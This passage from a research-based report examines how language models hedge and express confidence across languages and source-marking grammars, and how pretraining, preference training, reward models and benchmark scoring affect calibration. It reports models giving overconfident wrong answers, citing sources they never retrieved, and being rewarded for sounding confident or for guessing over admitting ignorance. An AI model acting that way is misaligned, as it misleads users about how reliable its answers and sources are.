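The Japanese figure also depends on how the annotators rated *to omou*, "I think", which appears in four of GPT-4o's five most frequent Japanese hedges. The Japanese annotators rated it as weak, while the German and French annotators rated the equivalent phrases, *ich denke* and *je pense*, as moderate. Each group may have been right about its own language, but the difference would be smaller if "I think" were rated the same way in every language.

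Strong wording was no guarantee of a right answer in any language. On average, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong.

| Language | Replies with a marker | All answers wrong | Strongly worded answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29% | 19% | 11% |
| French | 89% | 24% | 16% |
| German | 55% | 22% | 15% |
| Japanese | 77% | 23% | 15% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 18% |

Rathi and colleagues found that overconfidence was worse in every other language than in English. Much of that difference comes from accuracy rather than wording, since GPT-4o got more questions wrong overall in the other languages. In all five languages, its strongly worded answers were wrong 6 to 8 percentage points less often than its answers as a whole, so its boosters were a weak sign of accuracy, and about equally informative in each.

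The Llama models did much worse, with 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers wrong. In German, the smaller one got only 23% of all its answers right, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its overconfidence there is probably due more to its trouble with the German questions than to German boosters.

A model can also pick up a language's way of writing without learning when to hedge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested models trained only to predict text, in English, Japanese and Classical Chinese. None hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The Classical Chinese model hedged more on familiar questions (8.3% of answers) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). Japanese speakers hedge often, but the Japanese models hardly hedged at all, perhaps because they were trained partly on Wikipedia. The models were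 all tiny by current standards, and the Japanese test had only ten questions.

### How bilingual readers respond

If GPT-4o hedges more in Japanese, Japanese readers might be better protected from its errors. To test this, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people who spoke English and Japanese, and 45 each for French and German. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weak expressions in it.

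Each person played the accept-or-look-up game with 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. The same people answered in both languages, so a difference between the languages can't come from one group being more trusting than another.

People relied on weak, moderate and strong expressions more often in Japanese than in English. They relied on strong expressions 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. Reliance on weak and moderate expressions did not differ significantly between English and either French or German.

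People can reasonably ignore *to omou* if it ends a large share of ordinary claims, because it then gives them little information about any one claim. Frequent hedging could also explain why boosters were more persuasive in Japanese, since boosters stand out more where people seldom use them.

Rathi and colleagues conclude that readers' behaviour cancels the benefit of the extra hedges. They measure risk by multiplying the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong by the share that people rely on. For GPT-4o, this gives 11.7% in Japanese (0.149 × 0.789) and 7.5% in English (0.113 × 0.663).

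However, this measure covers only strongly worded answers, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of having fewer of them. Multiplying it by the share of strong expressions corrects for that. In English, readers would accept a strongly worded error in about 3.1% of all marked answers (0.42 × 7.5%). The Japanese figure would be the same if 27% of the markers were strong. The published text doesn't give that share, but it can't be above 41%, because 59% were weak. The Japanese risk could therefore be higher or lower than the English one, even before counting the hedged errors that readers accept.

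The experiment shows that counting hedges in Japanese would give too favourable a picture. It is less certain whether readers' behaviour cancels the benefit completely, partly because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. People who speak fluent English may also read Japanese hedges differently from those who don't.

### Translating a calibrated answer

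A faithful translation can therefore make a well-chosen hedge less effective. Suppose English readers accept 40% of the invented model's 20 hedged answers, 12 of which are wrong, and Japanese readers accept 60% after a literal translation. If neither group can tell which hedged answers are wrong, the English readers accept about five of the 12 errors and the Japanese readers about seven, even though the translation is correct and the answers are equally accurate in both languages.

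A translator who wanted to keep the warning would need a Japanese phrase that readers take as seriously as English readers take "I think", perhaps one closer to "it might be". A translator working into English might do better to omit a routine *to omou*, because a literal "I think" could lead readers to check an answer that was never in doubt.

Dictionaries don't list how much people rely on a claim hedged with a given phrase, so developers would need to survey readers in each language, as researchers have done for English probability words. Stating confidence as a number would avoid part of the problem. "About 40%" has an exact equivalent in Japanese, although readers of the two languages may still act on it differently.

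Translating a finished answer is also different from asking the question again in another language. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 19% in English to 23% in Japanese on the same questions, so its hedges would have to convey more doubt in Japanese to be equally well calibrated. A developer who has tested hedges only in English doesn't know how accurate the model is in Japanese or how Japanese readers will interpret its wording.

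### Grammar that marks the source

An English speaker can say "Ahmet saw Ali" without indicating how they know. A Turkish speaker normally has to choose between two past-tense endings, *-DI* and *-mIş*, where the capitals mark sounds that change to match the rest of the word. In the traditional account, *-DI* is for events the speaker witnessed and *-mIş* is for events they heard about or inferred.

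A widely used 1988 classification of these meanings by the linguist Thomas Willett separates direct evidence, which comes through the senses, from indirect evidence, which comes from other people's reports or from inference. Alexandra Aikhenvald's 2004 survey, *Evidentiality*, makes finer distinctions between sight and the other senses, between inference from visible traces and assumption based on general knowledge, and between general hearsay and quotation from a named source.

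Languages divide up this range differently. The Turkish examples below come from Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*. The examples from Cuzco Quechua, a language of Peru, come from Faller (2006), *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality at the Semantics/Pragmatics Interface*. Tuyuca, spoken in Colombia and Brazil, has five endings, which Janet Barnes described in 1984. Hyphens separate the meaningful parts of a word.

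| Language and meaning | Sentence | How the speaker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish, "Ahmet saw Ali" | *Ahmet Ali'yi gör-dü* (see-DIRECT PAST) | Witnessed it |
| | *Ahmet Ali'yi gör-müş* (see-INDIRECT PAST) | Heard about it or inferred it |
| Cuzco Quechua, "It is raining" | *Para-sha-n-mi* (rain-ONGOING-it-DIRECT) | Sees the rain |
| | *Para-sha-n-si* (rain-ONGOING-it-REPORTED) | Was told |
| | *Para-sha-n-chá* (rain-ONGOING-it-CONJECTURE) | Guesses or reasons that it is |
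| Tuyuca, "He played football" | *díiga apé-wi* (football play-SEEN) | Saw him play |
| | *díiga apé-ti* (football play-SENSED) | Heard the game but didn't see it |
| | *díiga apé-yi* (football play-INFERRED) | Saw traces, such as his footprints |
| | *díiga apé-yigi* (football play-REPORTED) | Was told |
| | *díiga apé-hĩyi* (football play-ASSUMED) | Finds it reasonable to assume |

A translator from English into Turkish or Tuyuca has to add information that the original may not contain. In translation from Turkish into English, rendering *-mIş* as "apparently" may sound more doubtful than the Turkish did, but leaving it out turns a second-hand report into a plain statement.

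### Source or certainty

Linguists disagree about whether these forms show only where information came from or also how certain the speaker is. If *-si* expresses weak confidence, a researcher can compare it with accuracy, as with "probably". But if it only means that someone told the speaker, it has no level of confidence to compare.

Faller argues that Cuzco Quechua evidentials don't directly express certainty. Her best evidence is that a speaker can use the reported form, *para-sha-n-si*, and then add "but I don't believe it" without contradiction. Neither *-mi* nor *-chá* allows this. People who use *-mi* are usually sure of the claim, but she attributes this to the quality of their evidence, since people tend to believe what they see.

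Cuzco Quechua also has separate forms for certainty and possibility. *Para-sha-n-puni* means "it is certainly raining", and *para-sha-n-man* means "it might be raining". Speakers can combine these forms with the evidentials, which suggests that the two sets have different functions.

The conjecture form is harder to separate from how certain the speaker is, because someone who uses it usually sounds less sure than someone who reports what they saw. Faller accepts that *-chá* may be both an evidential and an epistemic modal, as some linguists think English "must" is. Faller (2011) analyses inferential evidentials with a ranking of possible worlds, as Kratzer did for "must", while the other evidentials only limit which worlds count.

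Linguists also disagree about the direct form, *-mi*. Some have analysed it as marking certainty as well as direct evidence. Faller (2002), in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Cuzco Quechua*, instead proposed that it marks the best possible grounds for a claim. For a claim about rain, that means seeing the rain. But speakers also use *-mi* in "I don't believe it", where there is nothing to see and the best grounds are knowing one's own mind.

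The answer may vary even between closely related languages. Grzech argues in *The Non-Evidential Meaning of the Tena Kichwa 'Direct Evidential'* that neither analysis fits the same ending in a Quechuan variety of the Ecuadorian Amazon. A scoring rule that works for Cuzco Quechua might therefore fail for related languages.

A source marker's position in the sentence also complicates counting. Cuzco Quechua speakers can't put an evidential inside an if-clause, which Faller takes as one sign that it comments on the act of making a claim rather than being part of the claim. English speakers can say "if the cook has allegedly poisoned the soup, the police should make an inquiry", where the allegation may have reached someone other than the speaker. A word list that counted this "allegedly" as the model's own source marking would be wrong.

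### Turkish speakers and ten models

Karakaş and Şimşek tested whether the trustworthiness of a source affects the choice of verb ending in Turkish. They asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water…" and "According to the lady next door, the water…". The information is second-hand in both, so people should choose *-mIş* equally often if the endings mark only the type of source.

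Among the answers with one of the two endings, 68% had the direct past when the source was trustworthy and 52% when it wasn't. Just under 30% of all answers had neither ending, with little difference between the two conditions. So people's trust in a source affected the grammar they chose, which supports the view that the endings also reflect how far a speaker stands behind a claim.

The result fits more than one theory, though. People used the direct past for more than half of the neighbour's claims, although they had witnessed nothing. This could mean that *-DI* expresses commitment, or that it is an ordinary past tense and people switch to *-mIş* to distance themselves from a doubtful source. Karakaş and Şimşek say that their data don't show which is right.

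They then gave ten models 200 such sentences, three times each, with three different prompts. One simply asked for the missing word, another asked for a past-tense word, and the third offered one word with each ending. The results varied widely between models and prompts:

| Model | Any word | Past-tense word | Choice of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +9.6 | +13.4 | +12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Turkish version | +6.9 | +2.2 | +16.0 |
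| Qwen3 32B | +5.7 | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Orbita | −14.0 | +18.1 | +7.0 |
| 75 people | +15.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

The numbers are how many percentage points more often the direct past appeared with trusted sources. People shifted by 16 points. Gemma 3 27B shifted in the same direction with every prompt, while Orbita's direction depended on the prompt. The other six models showed small, reversed or no shifts in most tests. Many also failed at the basic task, and one produced usable words only when given two to choose from.

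Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that people and models differ clearly, which seems right for most of these models but less so for the two Gemma models. When choosing between two words, the Gemma models shifted by about as much as people did. Neither shift was statistically significant after correction for testing several models, but each model had only 100 sentences per condition, compared with 1,500 answers per condition from people.

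The accuracy scores make the models look worse than they should. Karakaş and Şimşek counted *-DI* as correct for trusted sources and *-mIş* as correct for distrusted ones. By this rule, most models scored between 50% and 58%, which the paper describes as near chance. The human participants would have scored only 58%, because they also used *-DI* for most distrusted sources. A fairer measure would compare how often models and people choose each ending.

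Six of the ten models were also small, with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 32 billion. The experiment shows that small models handle Turkish source marking unreliably, but it can't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### What a model can mean by "I saw" or "reportedly"

Even if a chatbot used the Turkish endings exactly as people do, it would be unclear what they meant, because a chatbot doesn't get its information in the ways that the grammar distinguishes. It gets some from training text, some from documents retrieved while answering, and some by combining facts. Tuyuca speakers choose among endings for five kinds of source, but a chatbot writing Tuyuca could use the ending for reports in almost every sentence, since nearly everything it has learned came from text that people wrote.

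Marking every fact as hearsay would be accurate but useless, like hedging every answer. The Turkish speakers often used the direct past for reports they trusted, so a chatbot that did this would probably sound doubtful about things nobody doubts.

According to Faller, even a Cuzco Quechua sentence without an evidential suggests that the speaker has direct evidence. English readers tend to take a plain statement as confident, but Quechua readers could also take it as first-hand.

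Whether a source claim can be true depends on what happened when the model produced the answer:

| Wording | When it could be accurate | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "I can see that…" | The user supplied a picture or document that shows it | Look at what the user supplied |
| "I read on the council's website that…" | The software retrieved that page for this answer | Open the page and check the software's record |
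| "I read somewhere that…" | The claim comes from training text | Usually impossible for a user |
| "Reportedly…" | Someone has reported the claim | Find a report |
| "It must be…" | The claim follows from other information in the conversation | Check the reasoning |

When a chatbot uses "I read" for a claim from a page it retrieved, a user can check that the page exists and supports the claim. If it retrieved no page, the answer may name a plausible newspaper that never carried the story. Even a developer who found a matching article in the training text couldn't be sure that the answer came from it. "I saw it happen" is false when a chatbot's description of an event is based only on text, even if the description is accurate.

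Karakaş and Şimşek make a related point when they describe many reliability problems in generated text as problems about the status of a source. A reader may want to know whether an answer rests on a document, the model's memory, an inference or nothing, and a degree of confidence doesn't provide that information. Two answers may each have a 70% chance of being right, but if one comes from a named page, the reader can check it in seconds.

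Source claims therefore need their own score. "The chapel reportedly dates from 1519" is misleading if nobody has reported that date, even if the date is right. If a guidebook gives that date, the source claim is accurate even if the guidebook is wrong. A researcher who checks only the date would miss both the invented source and the accurate attribution.

"Reportedly" is the hardest of these to score, because it is true of almost any written claim. It helps readers only if the model reserves it for claims with weaker support. Researchers could test that by comparing the accuracy of answers with and without the word. Lower accuracy in answers with the word would show that it tracks accuracy, but not that the model can identify where its information came from.

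### How models respond to hearsay

To pass on a source marker properly, a model has to treat a rumour differently from an established fact. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested this with pairs of prompts that differed only in how they introduced a new piece of information. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. One prompt introduced such news as "something else you learned", and the other began it with "Someone said that". The model estimated a probability before and after receiving the new information.

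All 15 versions of models tested moved in the expected direction on average, and 13 moved significantly less when the information was hearsay. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Average shift, "you learned" | Average shift, "someone said" | Moved the wrong way, "you learned" | Moved the wrong way, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | 19.9 points | 9.2% | 11.7% |
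| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 points | 18.9 points | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 28.3 points | 24.2 points | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 points | 16.7 points | 16.3% | 19.2% |

The first three models gave hearsay about 15 to 20% less weight than stated information. It isn't clear whether this reduction is large enough, because Jhang had no human answers to compare with, and a remark from an unknown person may deserve a lot of trust or very little. The wrong-way moves are harder to justify, since evidence against rain, even a rumour, shouldn't usually make rain seem more likely. The wording may have caused some of them, because "someone" could be a person in the scene with a reason for speaking.

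Models seem worse at telling a good source from a bad one. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news site had given a certain figure and asked it to answer again. How far the models changed their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, both close to zero. When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site just 51 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

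The task was a little artificial, because most of the figures were a half, a third, twice or three times the true value. A sensible reader might reject such a figure whoever published it, and GPT-5 kept its answer in 92% of the cases where it had been right and the site was wrong. But when the researchers asked the models to rate each source first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with expert ratings, and the models then changed their answers more for the sources they had rated highly. Without that request, they seem to have made little use of the information they had about the sites.

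Ashkinaze and colleagues also told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the attribution, or presented the figure as retrieved text, and got similar results. This is a concern for chatbots that search the web, because a model that gives equal weight to a gossip site and a national statistics office has no basis for adding "reportedly" to claims from the first and stating claims from the second plainly.

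How a source is phrased also affects whether models accept a claim. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave models false statements in 19 forms and recorded how often each form changed their answers. Sensibly, appeals to an authority ("according to the World Factbook") persuaded the models more than average, and reports of someone's belief ("my brother believes") and weak claims ("might be") persuaded them less. But hearsay ("I've heard that") was about as persuasive as average, and the models were especially likely to accept a false claim in the tone people use with small children. The models had at most 30 billion parameters, so leading models may respond differently.

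Models can also struggle to separate a report from the truth of what it reports. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave ten openly available models statements such as "I vaguely remember that X" and asked, "Do I vaguely remember that X?" The answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. The models usually answered correctly when X was true, but only 33% of the time when it was false. They often checked whether X was true instead of answering the question.

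Telling the models not to check the facts raised their score on false claims from 33% to 62%, so they could often distinguish reporting a claim from endorsing it when the task was clear. Speakers of Cuzco Quechua make the same distinction when they report someone else's claim that it is raining and add that they don't believe it. A model that confuses the two might drop a false rumour from a summary of what people are saying, or correct it without mentioning that anyone said it.

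These four experiments test how models read source phrases, but a model that reads them well may still misuse them when it writes. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model a document that presents a claim as a rumour, asking about the claim, and checking whether the answer still presents it as one. In Turkish, they could check whether the model takes a report marked with *-mIş* and restates it with *-DI*.

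## Tracing how training changes the use of hedges

Most tested models hedge their answers only when prompted to. This tendency must come from their training. Learning from text, imitating example responses and preference training could each change how often a model hedges, how well its hedges track its reliability, or both.

### Hedges in ordinary text

People sometimes hedge when they are not in doubt, so a model that learns from their writing may pick up hedges that have little to do with doubt. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, looked for signs of this in davinci, a GPT-3 model trained only to predict text. They gave it trivia questions followed by the opening of an answer, such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and recorded how it continued. They tried 50 openings on four sets of questions.

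Davinci was less accurate after boosters, such as "I'm certain it's", than after hedges (40% versus 47%), even though people who write "I'm certain it's" usually have a reason to. On one set of questions, it scored 42% after that phrase, 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 63% with no opening phrase.

The researchers suspected that davinci was imitating internet forums. They searched the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for two confident phrases and two doubtful ones:

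| Phrases | Uses per million words in questions | Uses per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help often write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people who know the answer often reply politely with "I think this should work for you". A model trained on such posts could learn to associate confident phrases with people who don't know the answer.

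This is plausible, but it explains only part of the result. Most of the harm came from verbs such as "realize", which present a claim as already settled, and the forum counts don't include those verbs. Davinci got 14% of the capital cities right after "We realize it's", but got a perfect score after many other openings. The researchers also didn't train a model without the forum posts to see whether the pattern disappeared. The gap between hedges and boosters was also smaller in a later model, at about 8 points for davinci but 3 for GPT-4.

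Percentages had similar problems. On one question set, davinci was right only 57% of the time after "I'm 90% sure it's". Raising the figure from 90% to 100% lowered the probability davinci gave to the right answer in 21 of 28 comparisons. When the researchers read 100 forum passages containing "100%", only three expressed complete certainty. Many negated the figure, as in "I'm not 100% sure".

### Examples of good responses

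Ulmer and colleagues counted epistemic markers in 10,000 examples from each of four public datasets (Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat) for instruction tuning, the next stage of training. Boosters outnumbered hedges in all of them except Tülu 3. A model that imitated the other three would presumably learn to sound confident.

However, the list of boosters includes "will", "should", "have to", "fact" and "evidence". A recipe instruction such as "you should let the dough rest" would therefore count as confident, and such sentences are common in datasets of instructions and advice. In three of the datasets, Ulmer and colleagues classed most of the markers as neutral or ambiguous. The counts are thus weak evidence that this stage teaches overconfidence.

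Ulmer and colleagues also found that the markers most common in news, books, Reddit comments and research papers tended to be the most common in the answers of six commercial models (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53). Some correlation is expected, since "will" is more common than "indisputably" in almost any English text. The result shows that models have roughly human vocabularies, but not that a dataset with more boosters produces a model that uses more of them. Testing that would require training the same model on two versions of a dataset, one with the hedges removed.

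### What raters and reward models prefer

Preference training has attracted the most suspicion, mainly because of *Relying on the Unreliable*, the study with the capital-cities game. Before that experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave nine GPT, Claude and Llama 2 models 284 multiple-choice exam questions, using 49 prompts. With an ordinary prompt, at most 5% of answers contained any epistemic marker. Across the other prompts, most of which asked for a level of certainty, 20% of answers contained a booster and 14% a hedge. Six of the nine models used significantly more boosters than hedges.

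Answers with boosters were right more often than answers with hedges (53% versus 32%, compared with 25% for guessing), but they were still wrong nearly half the time.

To find where the tendency to use boosters came from, the researchers compared three GPT-3 models. Davinci was trained only on text, text-davinci-002 was also trained on example responses, and text-davinci-003 had preference training as well. The first two used more hedges than boosters, and the third used more boosters than hedges. Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between their base and chat versions.

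This suggests that preference training is responsible, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The GPT-3 models were successive products, and OpenAI may have changed more than one thing between them. Llama 2's chat versions had gone through both later stages of training, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

Zhou and colleagues then examined an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with openings such as "I think it's" as the response. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

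The gaps between these scores matter more than the scores themselves. Under the usual training formula, the difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a rater would choose one response over the other:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

| Comparison | Difference in average score | Predicted chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain over booster | 3.21 | 96% |
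| Booster over hedge | 2.68 | 94% |
| Plain over hedge | 5.89 | 99.7% |

The reward model therefore disliked boosters too. Training against it would favour plain statements above all, which is what chatbots mostly produce.

The raters' preference against hedges was much milder than the reward model's. In the four datasets used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Boosters appeared in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with boosters. The reward model's preference may have been so much stronger because it was scoring bare openings, while the raters had read whole responses.

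Hedged answers tend to be worse, as they were in the exam test, so a rater who cared only about accuracy and never noticed the hedges would still reject them more often. The data therefore don't quite support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that people are biased against uncertainty. To isolate a bias, researchers have to change the expressed confidence while keeping the answer the same.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to numerical confidence scores. They took pairs of responses, one better than the other, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each response. When two copies of the same response differed only in their score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a high score (7 to 10) to the one with a low score (0 to 3). This preference is reasonable for the better responses, but it was just as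 consistent for the worse ones, where a low score would have been a useful warning.

The test is more extreme than adding "I think". Ending a response with "Confidence: 1" comes close to retracting it, and some human raters would mark it down too. Still, the test shows that a reward model can reward expressed confidence separately from quality.

Leng and colleagues also tested models before and after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, two models gave a wide spread of confidence scores before training and mostly high ones afterwards. One was trained using a reward model and the other directly on preference comparisons, so the effect doesn't depend on having a separate reward model.

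In a larger test on six question sets, standard preference training with a reward model generally improved accuracy but also raised the models' calibration error and lowered their AUROC, so the stated scores became less informative as well as higher. The models were small (7 or 8 billion parameters), and Leng and colleagues measured numerical scores rather than hedges.

### Recent models as raters

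Language models now often stand in for human raters, so how they react to hedges matters. *Style over Substance* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) gives good evidence on this, although its subject is academic reviewing. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in a confident style and a cautious style, with the same scientific content. Six models then reviewed the two versions separately, and all six gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one.

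Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21% of the papers, and did the opposite for 2.8%.

Those rewrites differed in boosters as well as hedges. In a separate test with three of the models, the researchers used fixed rules to add hedges to the confident versions and left the boosters in place. This is how the hedged versions fared against the same papers without the added hedges:

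| Reviewer | Hedged version scored higher | Same score | Hedged version scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 70% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 55% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26% | 34% | 40% |

Adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered the scores from all three reviewers. This could mean that models, like the OpenAssistant reward model, prefer text with few markers of either kind. But scores may also have dropped because the added words made the sentences clumsy. The cautious rewrites are better evidence on this point because they came from a model rather than a set of rules, and all six reviewers still scored them below the original papers.

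The cautious rewrites hedged heavily, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. A reviewer could also argue that saying a method "appears to" work is a weaker claim than saying it works, so the paper deserves a lower score even if the results are identical. The study doesn't show how the same models would rate a short answer with one well-placed "probably". But its results make it risky to assume that replacing human raters with models would remove the penalty on hedges.

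### Right-or-wrong scoring

Kalai and colleagues place much of the blame on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing always gives the better expected score, however small p is. Developers who choose the model with the best scores will tend to choose one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

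The same arithmetic applies to the later round of training on problems with checkable answers, if the reward is one for a right answer and zero for everything else.

Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and state the rule in the question. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and giving a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for a mistake. The expected score from answering is then:

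p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 90% requires nine. (For 75%, the paper suggests a penalty of two points, but its formula gives three. Two points would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

The invented model, which is right in 56 of its 80 plain answers and 8 of its 20 hedged ones, shows how the rule changes the best strategy:

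| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers everything | Says "I don't know" instead of hedging | Says "I don't know" to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 56 | 0 |
| 1 point | 28 | 32 | 0 |
| 3 points | −44 | −16 | 0 |

By declining the questions on which it would have hedged, the model loses eight points if there is no penalty for wrong answers and gains four if the penalty is one point. With a three-point penalty, it would do best to decline every question, because even its unhedged answers are right only 70% of the time.

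The calculation concerns whether to answer at all, so it applies less directly to hedging. A grader who looks only for the right city will give "it's probably Lisbon" and "it's Lisbon" the same mark, so right-or-wrong grading does not reward a model for dropping hedges, adding them, or using them on the answers that warrant them. A mild preference for plain wording elsewhere in training could then be enough to remove hedges, since removing them would not lower test scores.

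Kalai and colleagues recognise that "I don't know" is only one way to express uncertainty. Others they mention are hedging, leaving out details and asking questions. They prove nothing about how much benchmarks have influenced training. Measuring that would require comparing models whose developers used different scoring rules.

### Stated confidence after preference training

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that preference training does not destroy a model's ability to express its confidence. The researchers compared several chatbots' stated confidence with the probabilities the models gave to their answers. Most of the chatbots' developers didn't publish those probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up.

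For GPT-4, stated confidence was better calibrated on all three question sets. The table gives the calibration error, for which lower is better:

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science) | TruthfulQA (common myths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated number | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Highest stated number among four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
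| Phrase from a list, such as "likely" | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |

For the last row, the researchers converted each phrase to a number using the University of Illinois survey of how ordinary readers interpret such phrases. GPT-4's phrases were still better calibrated than its repeated answers, so the benefit wasn't limited to numbers. Claude 1 was an exception, because its stated numbers were less well calibrated than its repeated answers on both science and myths.

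Better calibration did not always mean better discrimination. On a related measure of how well confidence picks out the right answers, GPT-4's repeated answers scored 0.95 on trivia and its stated confidence scored 0.94. On questions about common myths, stated confidence did clearly better, scoring 0.62 against 0.46.

This finding and that of Leng and colleagues can both be right because the two studies make different comparisons. Tian and colleagues compare stated confidence with the model's probabilities in finished chatbots, while Leng and colleagues compare stated confidence before and after preference training. A chatbot's stated numbers could get worse during that training and still be better than its probabilities, if the probabilities got worse by more.

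There is some evidence that post-training makes models' probabilities less well calibrated. Tian and colleagues found that preference training generally harmed the calibration of Llama 2 70B's probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely match its accuracy before reinforcement learning and match it less closely afterwards.

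Training on text and preference training have different goals, which helps to explain this. Suppose that in the training text, a sentence continues with "Lisbon" 60% of the time and "Porto" 40%. Training on text penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the model gives Lisbon 90%, its average penalty is 0.98, and if it gives Lisbon 60%, its average penalty is 0.67, the lowest possible. If a reward model then gives one point for Lisbon and none for Porto, the model earns 0.6 points on average by saying Lisbon 60% of the time, and one point by always saying it. Preference training therefore rewards the model for answering more consistently, whether or not it has learned anything new about which city is correct.

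Tian's study compared only Llama 2's probabilities before and after preference training. It didn't make that comparison for stated confidence, so it doesn't show that stated confidence becomes better calibrated after the training, although Ulmer and colleagues summarise it that way.

### Fewer hedges or less informative ones

A model may hedge less after training without its hedges becoming less informative, and the reverse is also possible. Here are three ways in which training might change the invented model's hedging while leaving its 64 right and 36 wrong answers the same:

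| Effect of training | Hedged answers | Right when hedged | Right when plain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40% | 70% | 0.60 |
| Removes half the hedges at random | 10 | 40% | 67% | 0.55 |
| Moves the hedges to random answers | 20 | About 64% | About 64% | 0.50 |
| Removes only the hedges on right answers | 12 | 0% | 73% | 0.67 |

Counting hedges doesn't show whether they have become more or less useful. In the third row, the count is unchanged even though the hedges have become useless. The last row has fewer hedges than before, but they are more useful. If half the hedges are removed at random, each remaining one is as good a warning as before, but fewer errors are hedged.

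*Relying on the Unreliable* compares versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 by counting hedges and boosters. The counts support the claim that preference training makes models use fewer hedges relative to boosters, but they don't show whether the remaining hedges are better or worse placed. Leng and colleagues measured informativeness in the same models before and after preference training, but for confidence expressed in numbers rather than hedges. The before-and-after results for Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 concern probabilities that a user never sees. The forum counts, the instruction data and the paper reviews involve no before-and-after comparison.

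There is fairly good evidence that preference training discourages hedging and inflates stated confidence, at least in the models tested. The evidence that it makes verbal hedges less informative is much weaker. Hedges may not have been very informative before preference training, since in an earlier experiment, tiny models that had only learned to predict text hedged no more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Not all later training reduces expressions of doubt. Gani and colleagues found more of them in models' working after training on long worked solutions.

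To test this directly, researchers could save a copy of one model after each training stage, give every copy the same questions, and compare how often the hedged and plain answers are right. Accuracy may also change between stages, so they would need to look separately at the questions that every copy gets right or every copy gets wrong.

### What developers ask for

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does this for the models in its products. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces the first version's list of default behaviours, which included "Express uncertainty". "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" explains that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

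Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a crucial part of training, so Anthropic could use it to counteract raters' habits.

A general request to express uncertainty doesn't specify which answers to hedge, so a model could satisfy it by hedging every answer.

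## Getting models to hedge more accurately

Developers who want a model to hedge more accurately can change its instructions, train it further, or edit its answers afterwards. Some methods aim to match the hedges to how often the answers are correct, and others to the model's own confidence. Any of these methods could make answers less accurate, work only on familiar kinds of questions, or cause the model to repeat a stock phrase.

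### Prompts about self-knowledge

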